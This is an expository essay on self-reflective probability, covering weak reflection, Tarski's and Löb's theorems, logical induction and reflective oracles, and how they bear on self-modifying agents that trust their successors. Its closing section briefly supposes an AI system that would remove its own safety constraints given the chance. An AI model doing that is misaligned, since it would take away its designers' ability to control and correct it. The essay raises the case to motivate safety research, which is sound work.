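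Weak reflection does not determine the probability of every self-referential sentence. *Meditations on Löb's theorem and probabilistic logic* (Maurmann, 2014) discusses sentences such as K ↔ p('K') > 0.5. The principle allows P(K) to be 0, 0.5 or 1, without favouring any of them.

### Why such a P exists

The paper's main theorem is that for any consistent theory T in L, some coherent P over L′ assigns probability 1 to every sentence in T and satisfies weak reflection. The proof treats reflection as a fixed-point problem.

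1. Let A be the set of all coherent P over L′ that give T probability 1. Each P is an infinite list of numbers between 0 and 1, one for each sentence, and so a point in a space with infinitely many dimensions. A is convex, meaning that a weighted average of two members is also a member: it corresponds to a weighted average of their distributions over models. A is also compact, which here means that every infinite sequence of members has a subsequence that converges to a member.
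2. For each P in A, write down its reflection axioms, which are all the sentences a < p('φ') < b for which a < P(φ) < b. Let f(P) be the set of all Q in A that give probability 1 to each of these axioms. Such a Q describes P correctly, but it may itself give φ a quite different probability.
3. f(P) is never empty. T does not mention p, so one can make any finite number of the axioms true by choosing suitable values for p. By the compactness theorem, T and all the axioms together have a model, and Q can put all its weight on that model. f(P) is also convex, because averaging two functions that give an axiom probability 1 gives another that does.
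4. f has a closed graph. That is, if P₁, P₂, … converge to P, Q₁, Q₂, … converge to Q, and each Qₙ is in f(Pₙ), then Q is in f(P). Suppose a < P(φ) < b. From some n on, a < Pₙ(φ) < b, so Qₙ gives a < p('φ') < b probability 1, and in the limit Q does too. With endpoints included this would fail, because P(φ) could sit exactly on an endpoint while every Pₙ(φ) lay just outside.
5. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem covers maps like f, which send each point of a non-empty compact convex set to a non-empty convex subset and have a closed graph. By this theorem, some P belongs to its own f(P). That P gives probability 1 to its own reflection axioms, which is weak reflection.

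(Kakutani's own theorem is for finitely many dimensions. As a commenter pointed out, the proof needs the extension by Fan and Glicksberg.)

The sentence H shows what happens at the fixed point. If P(H) is below 0.3, every Q in f(P) has Q(H) = 1. If P(H) is above 0.3, every Q has Q(H) = 0. At exactly 0.3, the only constraint is that Q places p('H') within every positive real distance of 0.3. Q's probability can be split in any proportion between values just below and just above 0.3, so Q(H) can be anything from 0 to 1. Plotted against P(H), the possible values of Q(H) form a horizontal line at height 1, a vertical drop at 0.3, and a horizontal line at height 0. The diagonal Q(H) = P(H) must cross this graph on the vertical part, at 0.3, whereas it could miss the graph of an ordinary function that jumped from 1 to 0.

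### Correction and reception

The first posted draft misstated Theorem 2 of the paper. It gave weak reflection only for sentences φ of the original language L, which do not contain p. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post pointed out that this version was trivial, because one can pick a single model of T, give each sentence probability 1 or 0 according to whether it is true there, and let p take those values for sentences of L. This is Tarski's hierarchy again, with p as the truth predicate for L. The statement was missing a prime. It should have been about L′, which the proof already covered. The trivial solution fails for L′ because a sentence equivalent to the claim that its own probability is less than 0.5 cannot have probability 0 or 1.

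One limitation raised in the same discussion is that T's axiom schemas do not apply to formulas containing p, since T cannot mention p. In ZFC, for instance, one could not use p to pick out a subset of a given set. Benja Fallenstein sketched how to extend the theorem, and Christiano agreed that the extension looked right. The mathematician John Baez wrote about the draft on his blog, and Christiano presented the result at Harvard that October, according to MIRI's *Probabilistic Metamathematics and the Definability of Truth* (2013).

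### No algorithm and no definition

The fixed-point argument proves that a suitable P exists but does not show how to compute one. Yudkowsky wrote at the time that the Löbian obstacle would not count as resolved without a computable specification and a worked example of a self-modifying agent that used it.

No computable P can meet the paper's conditions for theories such as Peano arithmetic or ZFC. P gives 1 to every provable sentence and 0 to every refutable one. If a program could compute P(φ) to any desired accuracy, one could run it until its estimate ruled out either 0 or 1. This would separate the provable sentences from the refutable ones, which no algorithm can do.

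The theorem also does not define P inside the language. The symbol p is a new primitive, and the reflection axioms that constrain it come from a P we already have. *A limit-computable, self-reflective distribution*, which reports joint work with Sam Eisenstat, later used a formula of arithmetic to define a P that satisfies weak reflection for that same formula. A program could calculate this P if it could consult a "halting oracle", an imaginary device that reveals whether any given program ever stops.

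T might prove something about the formula that conflicts with the reflection axioms, which would leave f(P) empty. To prevent this, the definition starts with a search for a proof in T that P does *not* behave in some particular way on finitely many sentences. If the search finds one, P is defined to behave in exactly that way. T would then have proved a falsehood about a calculation that it can check, so if T is consistent, no such proof exists. Because T cannot rule out any finite pattern of behaviour, the fixed-point argument works. But this also means that T can prove almost nothing specific about P. That weakens the main reason for wanting a definition, which is to let an agent reason concretely about its own probabilities.

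### The price of infinitesimal error

Under weak reflection, the sentence G, which is equivalent to p('G') < 1, has probability exactly 1, by step 1 of the argument against strong reflection. P therefore gives probability 1 to p('G') < 1. Since P(G) is greater than 1 − 1/n for every ordinary positive integer n, weak reflection also makes P give probability 1 to each sentence p('G') > 1 − 1/n. No ordinary number is less than 1 and greater than all of these bounds, so P gives probability 1 to nonstandard models where p('G') is less than 1 by an infinitely small amount.

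Fallenstein suggested thinking of P as the "standard part" of p, the ordinary number infinitely close to p's value, so that the two never differ measurably. But P gives G probability 1, which makes G false if we read p as the actual function P. To explain why coherence alone is not enough, the *Walkthrough* describes a function with P(φ) = 1 and P(p('φ') = 1) = 0, and objects that it "lies about itself". Every P that satisfies weak reflection has this same property when φ is G.

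Another oddity arises if T proves, as ZFC does, that every positive number exceeds some 1/n. P then gives probability 1 to the sentence "for some n, p('G') < 1 − 1/n", but probability 0 to each of its instances for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. An agent with these beliefs would be sure that some n satisfies the inequality, but also sure, for each n it could name, that this n does not.

This defect is still milder than that of the descending chain of theories T−0, T−1, …, which prove false statements about ordinary proofs. The theorem allows any consistent T, even the set of all true sentences of arithmetic, so P can be entirely right about arithmetic. P then errs only on sentences that contain p.

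The same infinitesimal gap stops Löb's argument. For any sentence θ, Maurmann constructs a sentence L with L ↔ (if p('L') > 0, then p('θ') = 1). Suppose P(L) > 0. By weak reflection, P gives probability 1 to p('L') > 0. Together with L, this gives positive probability to p('θ') = 1, so P(θ) = 1 by the limited converse. Therefore "if P(L) > 0, then P(θ) = 1" is true of P, and this is what L states. Löb's proof would next infer L and then θ. Here, however, if P(θ) < 1, then P(L) = 0. P gives probability 1 to p('L') being positive but infinitesimal, and so gives L probability 0 even though L is true of P.

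### Is Tarski's theorem an artifact of infinite precision?

The paper ends by suggesting that Tarski's result can be seen as "an artifact of the infinite precision" that complete certainty requires. This fairly describes why strong reflection fails, since the contradictions from G and H both depend on an exact comparison at a boundary, and an arbitrarily small tolerance removes them.

It fits Tarski's own theorem less well. *Truth and meaningfulness* (Weaver, 2025) states the theorem for every consistent formal system with a minimum of expressive power. L′ is an ordinary language with two-valued logic, so the theorem applies to it. No formula, even one that uses p, defines truth for L′ in any of the models over which P is defined.

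Tarski's theorem rules out even a crude numerical approximation to truth within the language. Suppose some function t in the language came within 0.4 of the right truth value for every sentence, counting true as 1 and false as 0. Then "t('φ') > 0.5" would be a perfect truth predicate, which the theorem forbids. The paper's result is possible because p has to match P(φ), which is an average over many models, instead of the truth value of φ in a particular model. For example, H is either true or false in any one model, while p('H') is about 0.3. The average can refer to itself only with an infinitesimal error.

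*Infinitesimally False* applies infinitesimals to truth itself. It starts from Łukasiewicz logic, in which truth values run from 0 to 1 and "not φ" has the value 1 minus that of φ. The liar sentence then gets the value ½, and any finite set of self-referential sentences has a consistent assignment. In 1994 the logician Greg Restall found an infinite set that has none. Its key sentence R amounts to "for some n, R repeated n times is false", where each repetition lowers the value by the amount R falls short of 1. If R has the value 1, repetition never lowers the value, so R should be 0. If R falls short of 1 by any ordinary amount, enough repetitions bring the value down to 0, so R should be 1.

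The essay proposes giving R a value infinitesimally below 1 and letting "for some n" range only up to a fixed infinite number N. Over N repetitions, R's shortfall then adds up to nearly 1, and the contradiction disappears. But the bound N may also limit which numbers the theory can refer to. The essay concedes that the construction may reproduce Tarski's hierarchy, an ordered series of theories that can each define truth only for smaller theories.

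## Can such an agent trust itself, and does it need truth at all?

With weak reflection, a reasoner's beliefs about each of its own probabilities are accurate to within an infinitesimal error. To trust a successor of the same design, the reasoner must also believe that the design as a whole is reflective.

### Certainty about one's own reflection

Let R be the sentence of L′ stating that p is coherent, gives every theorem of T probability 1, and satisfies weak reflection for all sentences and all rational bounds. If P is weakly reflective, R is true when we read p as P, but P cannot give R probability 1. The proof again uses the sentence G, which is equivalent to p('G') < 1 and has probability 1 under P.

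1. Suppose that R holds and that p('G') < 1.
2. Weak reflection is part of R, so p gives probability 1 to the sentence p('G') < 1.
3. T proves that this sentence is equivalent to G. By coherence, p('G') = 1, which contradicts step 1.
4. So if R holds, then p('G') = 1, and G is false.
5. T can carry out steps 1 to 4 itself, so P gives probability 1 to "if R, then not G". Since P(G) = 1, it follows that P(R) = 0.

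A weakly reflective reasoner is therefore certain that it is not both weakly reflective and coherent. If it builds only successors that it believes have both properties, it will not build a copy of itself.

Cieśliński, Horsten and Leitgeb (2022), in *Axioms for Typefree Subjective Probability*, reached a similar limit by asking which principles a reasoner could accept as axioms about its own probabilities. Their basic system, RKf, combines the ordinary rules for adding probabilities with a rule called necessitation, by which everything the system proves gets probability 1. A reasoner that follows RKf is thus certain of its own axioms. One principle they tried to add is

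if Pr(Pr(φ) = a) > 0, then Pr(φ | Pr(φ) = a) = a.

For example, the reasoner should give rain 70% on the supposition that its probability for rain is 70%. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen thought this principle uncontroversial, but it makes RKf inconsistent. The counterpart of G is a sentence λ equivalent to Pr(λ) < 1. If Pr(λ) = 1 had positive probability, λ would have to be certain on the supposition that Pr(λ) = 1, but that supposition contradicts λ. So Pr(λ) = 1 has probability 0, and its negation, λ, has probability 1. The system has then proved Pr(λ) = 1, and by necessitation this statement must have probability 1, which contradicts the earlier result that it has probability 0.

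Adding the principle "if φ has probability 1, then it is certain that φ has probability 1" as an axiom also leads to a contradiction. Cieśliński and colleagues point out that this principle might still be true in some models of RKf, because the contradiction arises only when necessitation applies to its consequences. Likewise, weak reflection can be true of a reasoner that cannot be certain of it. The converse principle, "if it is certain that φ has probability 1, then φ has probability 1", is consistent with RKf.

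They also tried a stronger rule for infinite cases, which requires the probability that some number has property ψ to equal the limit, as n grows, of the probability that at least one of the first n numbers has it. The 2013 logic breaks this rule, as the sentence G showed. Adding the rule produces a consistent system, but that system proves that some number has a certain property while also proving, for each particular number, that it lacks the property. Cieśliński and colleagues consider this almost as bad as a contradiction.

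A reasoner can be certain of its own reflection if reflection asks for less. Let E[X] be the reasoner's expected value for a quantity X, and let the language contain a symbol for E. Expectation reflection requires only that

E['E[X]'] = E[X],

so that the reasoner's estimate of its own estimate is right on average. If its actual estimate of X is 0.6, it may think that the estimate is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.7. Christiano asked whether a reasoner could satisfy a principle like this and also give probability 1 to satisfying it, and the answer is yes.

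The proof is again a fixed-point argument. Given an expectation function F, consider the functions whose expectations for E match F and whose confidence in reflection is high enough. The required confidence is 1 − d, where d is the distance from F to the nearest reflective function H, so it rises as F gets closer to being reflective. A mixture meets both conditions if it gives weight 1 − d to the hypothesis that E behaves like H, and weight d to a second hypothesis that makes the average equal F. For example, if d = 0.1 and the estimates are 0.50 for F and 0.48 for H, the second hypothesis must assign 0.68, because 0.9 × 0.48 + 0.1 × 0.68 = 0.50. At a fixed point F is itself reflective, so d is 0 and the confidence is 1.

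The second hypothesis can require absurd values. For example, if F gives 0.9 and H gives 0.7, the hypothesis must assign 2.7 to a quantity that lies between 0 and 1. The proof therefore starts from a theory that puts only loose bounds on E. Weak reflection does not allow this balancing, because it requires near-certainty about each probability.

### The button, with probabilities

An agent can have good beliefs about itself and still act badly. Suppose the agents who can each leave the button to their successor now use the 2013 logic. Let Bₙ be the sentence "some agent after step n presses the button", and let agent n press if P(Bₙ) < 1 and wait otherwise. The diagonal lemma lets us write this rule in the language, with p in place of P.

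Suppose P(Bₙ) were less than 1. Since Bₙ₊₁ implies Bₙ, P(Bₙ₊₁) would also be less than 1. By weak reflection, P would give probability 1 to p('Bₙ₊₁') < 1, and hence to agent n + 1 pressing the button. But then P(Bₙ) = 1, a contradiction. So P(Bₙ) = 1 for every n. Every agent sees that P gives probability 1 to a later press and waits, so nobody ever presses the button.

The problem remains without an exact comparison with 1, even though exact comparisons caused the trouble with strong reflection. If agents press whenever the probability of a later press is below 99%, the same argument shows that it is never below 99%, so again they all wait. P's error about its own values is infinitesimal, but P still gives a probability of at least 99% to a press that never happens.

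Reflective oracles have the same weakness. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano developed them in *Reflective Oracles* (2015) as a foundation for game theory. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions of the form "does program M return 1 with probability greater than q?", where M may consult the same oracle. It answers yes if the probability is greater than q and no if it is smaller, and it may answer at random if the two are equal. A program could ask whether it will return 1 with probability greater than 0.5, then return 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. If the oracle answers yes half the time, the program returns 1 with probability exactly 0.5, so the oracle is allowed to answer at random. Fallenstein and colleagues proved that an oracle exists that follows these rules for all such questions at once.

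An agent can use the oracle to compare two actions even when its environment contains other agents reasoning about it. The agent describes a program that returns 1 with probability ½ + (u₁ − u₀)/2, where u₁ and u₀ are the expected utilities of the actions on a scale from 0 to 1, and asks the oracle whether this probability exceeds ½. The answer identifies a best action. When several such agents interact, their choices form a Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own strategy.

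For the button, let program Bᵢ return 1 if agent i presses or if Bᵢ₊₁ returns 1. Agent i must press if Bᵢ₊₁ is less than certain to return 1, and may do either otherwise. Suppose some Bᵢ were less than certain to return 1. Then Bᵢ₊₁ would be too, so agent i would press and Bᵢ would return 1 for certain, which is a contradiction. Every Bᵢ therefore returns 1 for certain, and no agent is required to press. It is possible that no agent ever does, and that each Bᵢ returns 1 only because Bᵢ₊₁ does.

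Some readers of these results saw no problem to solve, objecting that the agents' reasoning is an induction without a base case and that no real chain of agents is infinite. The difficulty also disappears if later outcomes matter less and less. If a press at step n is worth 1/2ⁿ, waiting at least halves the value, so the first agent presses. Fallenstein suggested limiting agents to goals of this kind. But that would exclude some goals people may have, since it implies that for some finite time t, a flourishing civilisation that lasts until t and then dies is almost as good as one that lasts forever.

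### Beliefs that change from day to day

The reasoners considered so far have a single, fixed set of probabilities. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) instead describes an algorithm that revises its probabilities every day as a slow theorem prover supplies it with proved sentences. Pₙ(φ), its probability for φ on day n, works like the price of a share that pays $1 if φ is true and nothing otherwise. The algorithm sets prices so that no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited sum. A trader could make such profits from any lasting flaw in the prices that an efficient program could detect. For example, if no efficient program can predict the digits of π, the price of "the nth digit of π is a 7" must approach 10 cents.

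Because the algorithm is computable, arithmetic can define Pₙ(φ), and the language needs no new symbol p. It also contains, for each day n, a sentence χₙ with

χₙ ↔ Pₙ('χₙ') < 0.5,

or "my probability for this today is below 50%". Garrabrant and colleagues proved that Pₙ(χₙ) approaches 0.5 as n grows. If the price kept falling to 40 cents, the sentence would be true on those days, and a trader could get rich by buying. If it kept rising to 60 cents, the sentence would be false, and a trader could get rich by selling.

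At a price of 49.99 cents the share is still worth $1. But a trader's orders must, by definition, vary continuously with the price, so a trader who buys heavily at 49.99 cents also buys heavily at 50.01, where the share is worthless. Because orders are continuous, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees a price at which the traders have nothing to gain.

The 2013 logic has a similar sentence H, but P never settles on which side of 0.3 the value p('H') lies. Pₙ(χₙ), by contrast, is an ordinary fraction, so a long enough calculation shows whether it is below 0.5. Later prices of χₙ then move to nearly 0 or nearly 1, which corrects the reasoner's earlier error.

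This also restores a version of strong reflection. For any efficiently computable list of sentences φ₁, φ₂, … and bounds a and b, if Pₙ(φₙ) lies between a and b by at least a small margin, then on day n the algorithm gives probability near 1 to the statement that Pₙ(φₙ) is between a and b. If Pₙ(φₙ) lies outside the bounds by at least a small margin, the algorithm gives that statement probability near 0. The margins and errors both shrink to zero as n grows.

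The result closest to what a self-modifying agent needs is about trusting its future beliefs. Roughly, conditional on later giving φ a probability above 95%, the algorithm now gives φ at least 95%. The condition has to take effect gradually as the later probability passes 95%, because a sharp cut-off would make the principle false. Suppose φ is equivalent to "my later probability for φ is below 50%". If the later probability is exactly 50%, φ is false, so trusting the later belief would be a mistake. Conditional on a later probability very close to 50%, the algorithm now gives φ about 50%. The axiom that made RKf inconsistent does not allow this kind of approximation.

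This kind of self-trust needs no truth predicate because it relates the reasoner's later probability for φ to φ itself. It also applies to conclusions the reasoner has not yet drawn. But it is a theorem proved about the algorithm, and it covers efficiently computable lists of sentences in the long run. It does not give the algorithm a single sentence, "whatever I conclude is true", to believe.

The algorithm's trust in its axioms is also limited. Starting from Peano arithmetic, it learns to assign high probability on day n to the claim that no proof of a contradiction has fewer than f(n) symbols, for any computable f, however fast f grows. But its probability for "Peano arithmetic is consistent" never approaches 1, because nonstandard models in which the statement is false remain possible. Garrabrant and colleagues also acknowledge that the algorithm is impractical because it wastes resources,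 makes no decisions, and has poor bounds on how soon it starts to behave well.

### Where undefinability returns

*At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) shows that the reasoner could not rule out the nonstandard models and still define its own probabilities. Suppose a probability function gives 1 to every sentence that is true of the ordinary numbers, and so 0 to every false one. If the function were definable in arithmetic, "φ has probability 1" would be a truth predicate for arithmetic, contrary to Tarski's theorem.

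The same result holds without any mention of the standard model. Cieśliński and colleagues tested a rule for infinite cases called the Gaifman condition. Mercier and colleagues prove that any probability function that meets this condition and assigns 1 to the theorems of Peano arithmetic also assigns 1 to all arithmetical truths and 0 to all arithmetical falsehoods. Peano arithmetic already proves every true sentence of the form "for some x, …" whose instances a calculation can check, so these sentences get probability 1. The condition then fixes the probability of sentences with one more switch of quantifiers, then two more, and so on.

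The Gaifman condition would rule out the mistake in the button problem. A probability function that met it could not assign probability 1 to someone pressing the button while assigning probability 0 to each particular press. But such a function cannot be defined in arithmetic.

Mercier and colleagues therefore drop the condition. They require only that theorems of Peano arithmetic get probability 1 and that the disjunction of two provably incompatible sentences gets the sum of their probabilities. Arithmetic can define some such functions. One method is to go through all sentences in order, accept each unless its negation follows from Peano arithmetic and the sentences already accepted, and give accepted sentences probability 1 and the rest 0. Averaging several of these functions gives probabilities in between. A program can produce estimates that converge to these probabilities, but it cannot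 determine how far off the current estimate is, or in which direction. As with the 2013 logic, no computable function meets the requirements.

Logical induction doesn't conflict with this, because its probabilities on any given day violate the requirements. It may not yet assign probability 1 to a theorem with a long proof, and its beliefs are coherent only in the limit. Mercier and colleagues end by looking for a computable probability function that learns logic without knowing every theorem in advance. Garrabrant's algorithm comes close, though it supplies a sequence of functions instead of one, and it converges too slowly to meet their objection to limits.

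### Does the theorem limit real AI systems?

In the abstract they posted with *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff attribute the Löbian obstacle to building the formalism "in the most straightforward way", and do not present it as a proof that AI must fail. They report that technical methods can avoid the obstacle but leave the underlying puzzles about rational coherence only partly solved.

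Majumdar (2026) makes a stronger claim about today's generative models in *Diminishing Returns in Expanding Generative Models and Gödel–Tarski–Löb Limits*. He considers a sequence of ever larger systems, each solving every task its predecessors solved, and measures a system's capability as the share of tasks it solves from a fixed distribution. His main theorem states that the gain in capability from one system to the next must approach zero.

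This theorem uses no mathematical logic. The share of solved tasks never falls and cannot exceed 100%, so the gains have to shrink. They shrink even if the systems solve 50% of tasks, then 75%, then 87.5%, and so on towards all of them, so the theorem sets no ceiling on capability. It also doesn't show how soon progress slows.

Majumdar cites Tarski's theorem in arguing that some logical tasks always remain unsolved. He models a system's reasoning as a consistent theory whose axioms a program can list. By Rosser's strengthening of Gödel's theorem, each such theory leaves some sentence neither proved nor refuted. This claim is correct, and his proof uses nothing else. He includes Tarski's theorem only as a further source of unsolvability, and the task it excludes, defining arithmetical truth in the language of arithmetic, is impossible for humans too.

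Majumdar's argument also has a gap. He shows that the system does not solve the undecided sentence *by proof*, and infers that the system does not solve it at all. That follows only if the system can answer only by proof, but his framework also allows systems to answer by sampling from a probabilistic model. He also does not show that a language model's answers are the theorems of any consistent theory. Even if every stage leaves some sentence undecided, such sentences could make up a negligible share of the tasks anyone cares about, and the next system may decide the sentence that the previous one could not.

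A more useful dispute is whether designers need a theory of self-trust. One critic of MIRI's work doubted that Löb's theorem creates a practical difficulty, since humans seem perfectly capable of predicting their own behaviour. Defenders of the research worry that small risks add up over many self-modifications. A mind that modifies itself a billion times, with a one-in-a-million chance of a serious mistake each time, would make about a thousand such mistakes on average. Ordinary human judgement rarely achieves an error rate below one in a million, and one defender saw no way to get the necessary confidence without formally verified proofs.

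Abram Demski continues to work on tiling but has lost interest in the Löbian version. He thinks that proving a safety property for every action is a poor model of safe behaviour, and prefers agents that maximise expected value under uncertainty about logic. He considers reflective oracles insufficient for this because they let an agent foresee exactly what its successor will do, which makes trust easy. Sam Eisenstat has proved a limited tiling result for agents based on logical induction, and Demski hopes to extend it.

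His reason for continuing is that if an AI system would remove its safety constraints given the chance, its designers are in effect fighting it. Demski adds in *Understanding Trust* that a desirable property will not generally tile by itself. The argument that an agent will preserve the property relies on other features of the agent. These must survive self-modification too, so one has to study whole designs.

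Another researcher suggested to Demski that it might be easier to keep the learning algorithm as its designers wrote it, while letting whatever it learned become very capable. Designers could then reason about where a known algorithm leads, without a general theory of agents that rewrite themselves. Demski replied that if we don't understand what such a system has learned, we can't rule out that it contains agents with their own views about self-improvement. He also doesn't think it is enough to know what the algorithm would eventually converge to, because any interesting learning system would take too long to get there.
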